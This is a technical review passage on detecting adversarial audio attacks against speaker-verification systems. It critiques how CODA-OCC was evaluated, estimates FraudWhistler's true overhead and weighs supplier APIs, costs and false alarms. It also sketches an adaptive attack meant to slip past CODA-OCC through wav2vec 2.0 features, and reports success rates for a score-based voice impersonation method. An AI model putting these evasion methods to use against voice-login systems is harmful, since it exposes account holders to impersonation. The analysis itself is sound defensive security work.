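Wang and colleagues attribute the misses to the attacker and the baseline using different recognisers. This explanation can apply to only about half of the collection, because ResNet, the baseline's recogniser, was the surrogate or one of three surrogates for 304,705 of the 629,735 recordings (48%). The results table doesn't separate these recordings from the attacks computed without ResNet, so it can't show that the mismatch caused the misses.

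The test set also includes attacks that would fail on ResNet. The collection contains one digital file for each speaker and surrogate setting, so Wang and colleagues evidently did not remove attacks that failed on other recognisers. Among the attacks computed without ResNet, 57% on average failed against it as digital files and about 61% failed after playback. These figures exclude the attacks computed with simulated playback, and the study doesn't report how often those succeeded against ResNet.

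If the test set has the same mix as the whole collection and the baseline caught every attack computed with ResNet, its overall miss rate of 30.0% means that it missed 58% of the other attacks, almost the same as the share of them that failed on ResNet. Other patterns of misses could give the same total, but if the baseline missed mainly these failed attacks, CODA-OCC's advantage came mostly from flagging files that posed no threat to this recogniser.

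Part of the 30.0% also comes from the choice of threshold. At its EER threshold, the baseline would miss 19.8% of attacks but raise more false alarms. CODA-OCC's threshold happened to give almost equal error rates on the test set.

It is unclear how Wang and colleagues set these thresholds. They report choosing the threshold and the final model by EER on the validation set, but they list only genuine speech in that set, and computing EER requires adversarial recordings too. AdvSV 2.0 contains another 82,471 adversarial recordings outside the test set, and some of them may have been used for validation. If so, the threshold relied on attacks very similar to those in the test set, even though CODA-OCC was trained only on genuine speech. An operator without such examples would have to set the threshold from genuine speech alone, and the miss rate could be different.

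The baseline did much better in Wu and colleagues' own white-box tests, where it detected 97.30% of attacks at a 5% false alarm rate and a perturbation bound of 10. That fits Wang and colleagues' explanation, but the two studies also used different recognisers, speech and attack settings, and Wu and colleagues did not play any recordings through a loudspeaker.

The vocoder was the only querying detector in the comparison. Wang and colleagues cite the stronger neural codec detector but did not test it, so their result may not hold for other querying detectors.

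### Attackers who know about the sphere

None of the attacks in AdvSV 2.0 was designed to evade CODA-OCC. An adaptive attacker would look for a perturbation δ that makes the recogniser accept the recording while keeping the detector's score d(x + δ) below the detection threshold. Since neural networks compute d, an attacker with the detector's parameters could use its gradient as easily as the recogniser's.

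An attacker might not even need those parameters. Anyone can download wav2vec 2.0, so the attacker could add a term that keeps its features close to those of the original recording:

minimise L(x + δ) + μ ‖w(x + δ) − w(x)‖²

Here L is small when the recogniser accepts the speaker, w(x) stands for the wav2vec 2.0 features, and μ sets how important it is to keep them unchanged. The original recording is genuine speech, so it normally lies close to the centre, and an attack with nearly the same features should too. This would work only if some perturbation could change the recogniser's score without changing the features much. Such perturbations may exist, because recognisers and wav2vec 2.0 learn to extract different information, but the 2025 study didn't test for them.

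### An experiment that would isolate the effect

To test whether the mismatch between recognisers causes the misses, a researcher would need to change only the recogniser. AdvSV 2.0 already contains most of the necessary recordings. Each of its four recognisers was the only surrogate for 5,669 digital files, all computed from the same source clips. The unaltered clips could serve as the genuine speech, so speakers, lengths and recording conditions would match.

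The researcher would run the vocoder detector four times, with a different recogniser supplying the scores each time. In each run, the detection threshold would come from genuine clips that are not in the test, at a false alarm rate of 1%. Let M(a, q) be the miss rate when the attacker used recogniser a and the detector queries recogniser q. The average effect of a mismatch is

Δ = average of M(a, q) over all pairs with a ≠ q − average of M(q, q) over all q

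Every recogniser appears equally often as surrogate and as queried recogniser in both averages, so differences in how hard they are to attack or protect should largely cancel out. CODA-OCC would be tested on the same files. Since it doesn't query a recogniser, its miss rates would directly show whether it detects adversarial examples made with some surrogates better than those made with others.

The researcher should calculate Δ twice, first for all attacks and then only for those the queried recogniser accepts. If Δ is large both times, Wang and colleagues' explanation is right and the mismatch is a security problem. If Δ is large only in the first calculation, most of the attacks the detector misses are ones the recogniser would reject. If Δ is small both times, this suggests another cause, such as playback or the difference in length.

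Testing the effect of playback would require playing the unaltered clips through the same loudspeakers, recording them on the same phones, and using these recordings as the genuine speech for the played-back attacks. CODA-OCC could then no longer tell the attacks from genuine speech by detecting that a loudspeaker was used.

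## What each design costs to run and maintain

Every login needs one recogniser run, because the system has to score the received recording whether or not it has a detector. An input-only detector adds no further runs. A model-querying detector also scores altered copies of the recording, and each copy needs a run of its own:

| Detector | Recogniser runs per login | Other work per login |
|---|---|---|
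| Input-only | 1 | The detector's own calculation |
| Vocoder, codec or learnable mask | 2 | Rebuilding or masking the audio once |
| FraudWhistler | 9 | Eight distortions and a small classifier |

These counts leave out the time needed to make the copies, which can be longer than the time needed to score them. In the screening test for FraudWhistler, quantisation added about 0.1% to the system's running time, while Griffin-Lim rebuilding added about 295 times the system's running time. Making one copy with Griffin-Lim can therefore take far longer than scoring eight copies made with simple distortions.

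### FraudWhistler's published overhead

Wang and colleagues timed FraudWhistler with ECAPA-TDNN as the recogniser:

| Part | Time | Memory |
|---|---|---|
| Recogniser | 178.6 ms | 84.647 MB |
| Making the distorted copies | 3.160 ms | – |
| Computing the features and classifying them | 0.268 ms | – |
| FraudWhistler in total | 3.428 ms | 2.324 KB |

The FraudWhistler paper concludes that the detector adds only about 1.92% to the running time. But the total is exactly the sum of the distortion and decision times, so it omits the time the recogniser takes to score eight copies of the audio. The memory figure of 2.324 KB is also incomplete. At 16,000 samples a second and two bytes per sample, that is less than a tenth of a second of audio, so it can't include the copies.

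The missing cost is easy to estimate. If the recogniser scores the copies one after another and each takes 178.6 ms, the extra time is

8 × 178.6 + 3.428 ≈ 1,432 ms

A login would then take about 1.6 seconds instead of 0.18. This estimate is calculated from the published times, and nobody appears to have measured it.

The 1.4-second figure may be too high for a fast machine. In the screening test, the six chosen distortions together took about 40% as long as a run without distortion. For a recogniser that takes 178.6 ms per run, that would be more than 70 ms, but the table gives 3.160 ms. The two results would agree if a run in the screening test took about 8 ms, as it might on a graphics processor. Eight extra runs would then take about 62 ms. Wang and colleagues' server had both ordinary and graphics processors, and they don't specify which they used for the timings.

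Batching would also reduce the delay. None of the distortions depends on the recogniser's score, so the system can make all eight copies at once and send them through the network together with the original. A single short recording often leaves much of a graphics processor idle, so nine may take little longer than one. Batching would need only modest extra memory, because all nine recordings share one copy of the network's parameters.

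Batching saves less on a busy server, which can already fill its batches with recordings from different callers. FraudWhistler still multiplies the recogniser's work by nine, so the operator needs more machines. At 178.6 ms per run, a million logins take about 50 machine-hours without a detector and about 447 with it.

An operator could skip the copies whenever the recogniser rejects the original recording, since that attempt has already failed. This saves little computation if most callers are genuine, because the recogniser accepts nearly all genuine callers. The detector would also never examine failed attacks.

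### Running a whole attack on every input

Some detectors need far more than nine runs. The detector in *Attack as Defense* (Zhao, Yang and colleagues, 2021) attacks every image it receives, counts the steps needed to change the model's decision, and flags images that need too few. Adversarial images usually need only a few steps because most attacks stop soon after they cross the model's decision boundary. Genuine images tend to lie further from the boundary and take longer.

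The table shows the average number of model queries per genuine image, for four attacks and three image collections:

| Attack the detector runs | MNIST (handwritten digits) | CIFAR-10 | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| JSMA | 240 | 33 | 67 |
| BIM, L∞ limit | 148 | 65 | 4 |
| BIM, L2 limit | 352 | 129 | 7 |
| Decision-based attack | 319 | 744 | 451 |

The first three attacks need the model's gradients. The decision-based attack needs only the predicted label, so it would work with a closed service, but it used many more queries than the others on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet.

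Genuine inputs take more queries to check than adversarial ones. On CIFAR-10, the decision-based detector used 744 queries for a genuine image and 252 for an adversarial one. In a login service, where almost every recording is genuine, nearly all of the computation would go to checking honest users. Zhao and colleagues suggest stopping once an image has withstood enough queries to count as genuine. Their threshold for this detector was 409 queries, so stopping there would save less than half of the queries for a genuine image.

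At 178.6 ms per run, 744 queries would take more than two minutes, and 409 would take 73 seconds. Batching could do little to speed up a single login, because each step of an attack depends on the result of the previous one. These times are only a rough guide, since speech might need more or fewer steps than images.

### Input-only detectors can be large

MEH-FEST took 3.37 ms per recording because it only computes a spectrum and finds the quietest frame. CODA-OCC doesn't query the recogniser either, but it runs wav2vec 2.0, a much larger network than many recognisers.

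wav2vec 2.0 came out in 2020 in two sizes, with about 95 million and 317 million parameters. At four bytes per parameter, they occupy about 380 MB and 1.3 GB. ECAPA-TDNN used 84.647 MB, enough for about 21 million parameters, so the smaller wav2vec 2.0 is more than four times as large and the larger one about fifteen times as large.

Running time doesn't grow in direct proportion to size, because the networks process audio at different rates. ECAPA-TDNN usually receives 100 frames of features per second, while the main part of wav2vec 2.0 works on about 50. If each parameter is used roughly once per frame, the arithmetic for one second of speech is:

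- ECAPA-TDNN: 21 million × 100 ≈ 2.1 billion multiplications
- Smaller wav2vec 2.0: 95 million × 50 ≈ 4.8 billion
- Larger wav2vec 2.0: 317 million × 50 ≈ 16 billion

By this rough count, wav2vec 2.0 needs as much computation as two to eight recogniser runs. The true figure is probably higher, because its first layers process the waveform at a much higher rate. An input-only detector built on wav2vec 2.0 can therefore need more computation than scoring one rebuilt copy, and the larger version may need nearly as much as FraudWhistler's eight extra runs.

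The extra computation is smaller if the service already uses wav2vec 2.0 for something else. For example, the deepfake detector that Hwang and colleagues tested is also built on it. Two detectors could share one set of features, provided neither developer changed the network's parameters during training.

### Getting scores from a commercial service

A company that runs its own recogniser can read the scores directly, but one that rents a recogniser depends on what the supplier returns. Several suppliers have returned scores. Microsoft's *Text Independent*, a reference page for its Azure service, gives an example response with the decision "accept" and a score of 0.63. Amazon's Voice ID returned a decision and a whole-number score from 0 to 100, according to AWS's *AuthenticationResult*. Hiya, which sells voice verification, returns an identity score and separate scores for synthetic and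 replayed speech.

The detector must be able to submit altered audio as well as get scores. AWS's *Use real-time caller authentication with Voice ID in Connect Customer* explains that Voice ID authenticated callers in real time. A service built around live calls may give customers no simple way to have eight distorted recordings scored. Nine requests about one account in quick succession could also look like a score-based attack and trigger the supplier's limits.

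The supplier's scale can hide the change that the detector measures. In Hiya's *Verification thresholds*, a score of 0.5 means that a match and a mismatch are equally probable. On a probability scale, equal changes in the evidence produce unequal changes in the score. Let the evidence be the log-odds l, so that

p = 1 / (1 + exp(−l))

If rebuilding lowers the evidence l from 2 to −2, the score p falls from 0.88 to 0.12. If it lowers l from 8 to 4, also a drop of 4, p falls only from 0.9997 to 0.982. A strong attack could therefore produce a tiny score change. The operator can recover the evidence with l = ln(p / (1 − p)), but only if the supplier returns enough decimal places, because a score rounded to 1 can't be converted back.

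Some suppliers also charge for each request. Google Cloud's *Speaker ID pricing* lists verification at $0.01 per request, with free enrolment. At that price, a million logins would cost $10,000 with an input-only detector, $20,000 with one rebuilt copy and $90,000 with FraudWhistler. Aculab's *How is voice biometrics charged for on the cloud?* describes a similar fee for each call, based on the length of the audio.

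FraudWhistler cannot be used for verification if the supplier returns only decisions. An input-only detector avoids these restrictions. It can examine a recording before the company sends it to the supplier, so the company need not pay a fee for a flagged recording.

A model-agnostic detector can also be kept after a change of supplier, which has become a practical concern. Mitchell (2025), in *AWS & Google Have Left the Voice Biometrics Market, Microsoft Is Retreating*, reports that AWS announced the end of Voice ID in May 2025 and that Google removed its references to Speaker ID two months later. Microsoft's *What is speaker recognition?* gives 30 September 2025 as the retirement date for Azure speaker recognition. AWS ended support for Voice ID on 20 May 2026. A customer whose detector used scores from any of these services would have had to recalibrate it for a new recogniser.

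### Keeping scores away from attackers

Returning scores to customers can also help attackers. The impersonation method that Hwang and colleagues published in 2026 submits 50 known voices and records how closely each one matches the victim. It estimates the victim's embedding from these scores, then generates speech to match. Against five recognisers, it succeeded in 62.23% to 91.65% of cases with acceptance thresholds set at the EER, and in 17.03% to 59.83% with stricter thresholds. A slower version, which adjusts the generated voice after each set of scores, succeeded every time on all five recognisers, even at the stricter thresholds, with about 800 queries on average.

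An operator therefore has good reason to hide scores from the public, but can still use a model-querying detector. The detector can run on the same server as the recogniser, read the scores there and send only the final decision to the user. The operator has to remove the score from the full response, not just from the user's screen. Rejections by the recogniser and the detector should also look the same to the user, so that an attacker can't tell which one to work on.

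This separation is impossible when the recogniser runs on the user's phone. Anyone who controls the phone can inspect its memory and read scores as the recogniser computes them. The scores are exposed even without a detector, but a querying detector would give the attacker more of them to read.

### After a change of recogniser, microphone or attack

The three main kinds of detector need different maintenance:

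| What changes | Model-querying detector | Input-only, trained on genuine speech | Input-only, trained on attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recogniser | Rescore genuine audio and reset the threshold or classifier | Usually nothing | May need attacks computed on the new recogniser |
| Microphone or codec | Score genuine audio from the new source and reset | Collect genuine audio from the new source, then reset or retrain | Collect genuine audio and compute attacks on it |
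| Attack algorithm | Test again, and perhaps change the distortions | Test again | Compute new attacks and retrain |

Recalibrating a querying detector for a new recogniser is quick and inexpensive if the operator has kept suitable genuine recordings. For the vocoder detector, scoring 10,000 recordings and their rebuilt copies takes 20,000 recogniser runs, or about an hour at 178.6 ms each, plus the time to rebuild the recordings. FraudWhistler used 700 training recordings, so retraining its classifier takes 6,300 runs, or about 19 minutes. At a cent per run, the two jobs would cost $200 and $63. The learnable mask is harder to adapt because its network must be retrained with access to the new recogniser's gradients.

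Much of this work is needed anyway. The best acceptance threshold "varies highly with use cases", according to Microsoft's *Characteristics and limitations of Speaker Recognition*, so an operator who changes recognisers should already be scoring genuine recordings to choose a new threshold. An upgrade can also require new voiceprints for every customer, which is a much bigger job than an hour of recalibration. Phonexia, a Czech supplier, explains that a stored voiceprint worked only with the model that created it until the company's XL5 model added backward compatibility.

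The greater risk is that a supplier replaces its model without telling the operator. The old detection threshold then stays in place, and the false alarm rate can change abruptly. Hiya includes the model version in each result, so a customer can spot the change. Without that information, an operator would have to watch for a sudden rise or fall in the share of logins that the detector flags.

Input-only detectors are more vulnerable to changes in the audio. Hwang and colleagues tested a deepfake detector that had an EER of 2.85% on its usual benchmark. At the same threshold, it flagged 8.05% of genuine VoxCeleb1 recordings, nearly three times the expected rate. The detector looks for synthetic speech rather than small perturbations, but the result shows how a threshold chosen on one collection can fail on another. Querying detectors have this problem too. For example, the vocoder detector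 raised extra false alarms on YouTube speech.

Every login supplies a new recording, so genuine recordings are usually easy to obtain, subject to privacy rules and users' consent. But some logins may be attacks, and an attack that enters the training data unnoticed could train the detector to accept similar ones.

Classifiers trained on attacks cost the most to update. Each update needs new attacks, computed on a recogniser with accessible gradients. As an illustration, take 4,500 adversarial recordings, the number in each setting of the 2020 study by Li and colleagues, and 20 attack steps per recording. A gradient step costs about as much as three ordinary runs, so computing the attacks would take

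4,500 × 20 × 3 × 0.1786 s ≈ 13 hours

Batching would shorten this considerably, and the computing is affordable in any case. The harder task is finding out which new attacks to include.

### False alarms over a million genuine logins

CODA-OCC flagged 11.3% of genuine recordings in its test. FraudWhistler and its recogniser together refused 5.67% of genuine recordings in verification. In one million genuine logins, these rates would mean 113,000 and 56,700 refusals.

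The two figures don't show which detector is better. CODA-OCC's rate comes from a mixture of audiobooks and YouTube speech, while FraudWhistler's comes from newspaper sentences read by ten people whose voices were also used to train its classifier. On audiobooks alone, CODA-OCC's rate was 2.6%, or 26,000 refusals in a million. FraudWhistler's rate also includes the recogniser's errors, although without the detector it misjudged only one recording in 300.

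FraudWhistler's rate is also uncertain, because it comes from 17 refusals in 300 trials. If the trials were independent, the true rate could plausibly be between about 3.5% and 9%, or 35,000 to 90,000 refusals per million. Each speaker contributed 30 trials, so the range is probably wider.

A service could let refused callers try again, but this would also give attackers another chance. If false alarms were independent, about 12,800 genuine callers in a million would be refused twice at the higher rate and 3,200 at the lower one. The actual numbers would be higher because a noisy line or an unusual microphone is likely to cause the same false alarm again, and the same people would keep having trouble.

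If every refused caller instead spoke to a member of staff for three minutes, a million logins would take about 5,650 staff hours at a refusal rate of 11.3% and 2,835 at 5.67%. FraudWhistler's eight extra recogniser runs would take about 400 machine-hours for the same number of logins, and a machine-hour is normally much cheaper than an hour of staff time.

On these assumptions, one extra recogniser run per login takes about 50 machine-hours per million logins. Over the same million logins, cutting the false alarm rate by a tenth of a percentage point saves about 50 staff hours. The extra run is therefore worthwhile for a company with its own recogniser, even if it reduces false alarms only very slightly. For a company that pays a cent per request, the extra runs cost $10,000, or $200 for each staff hour saved, and the reduction would have to be several times larger than a tenth of a point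 to justify them.
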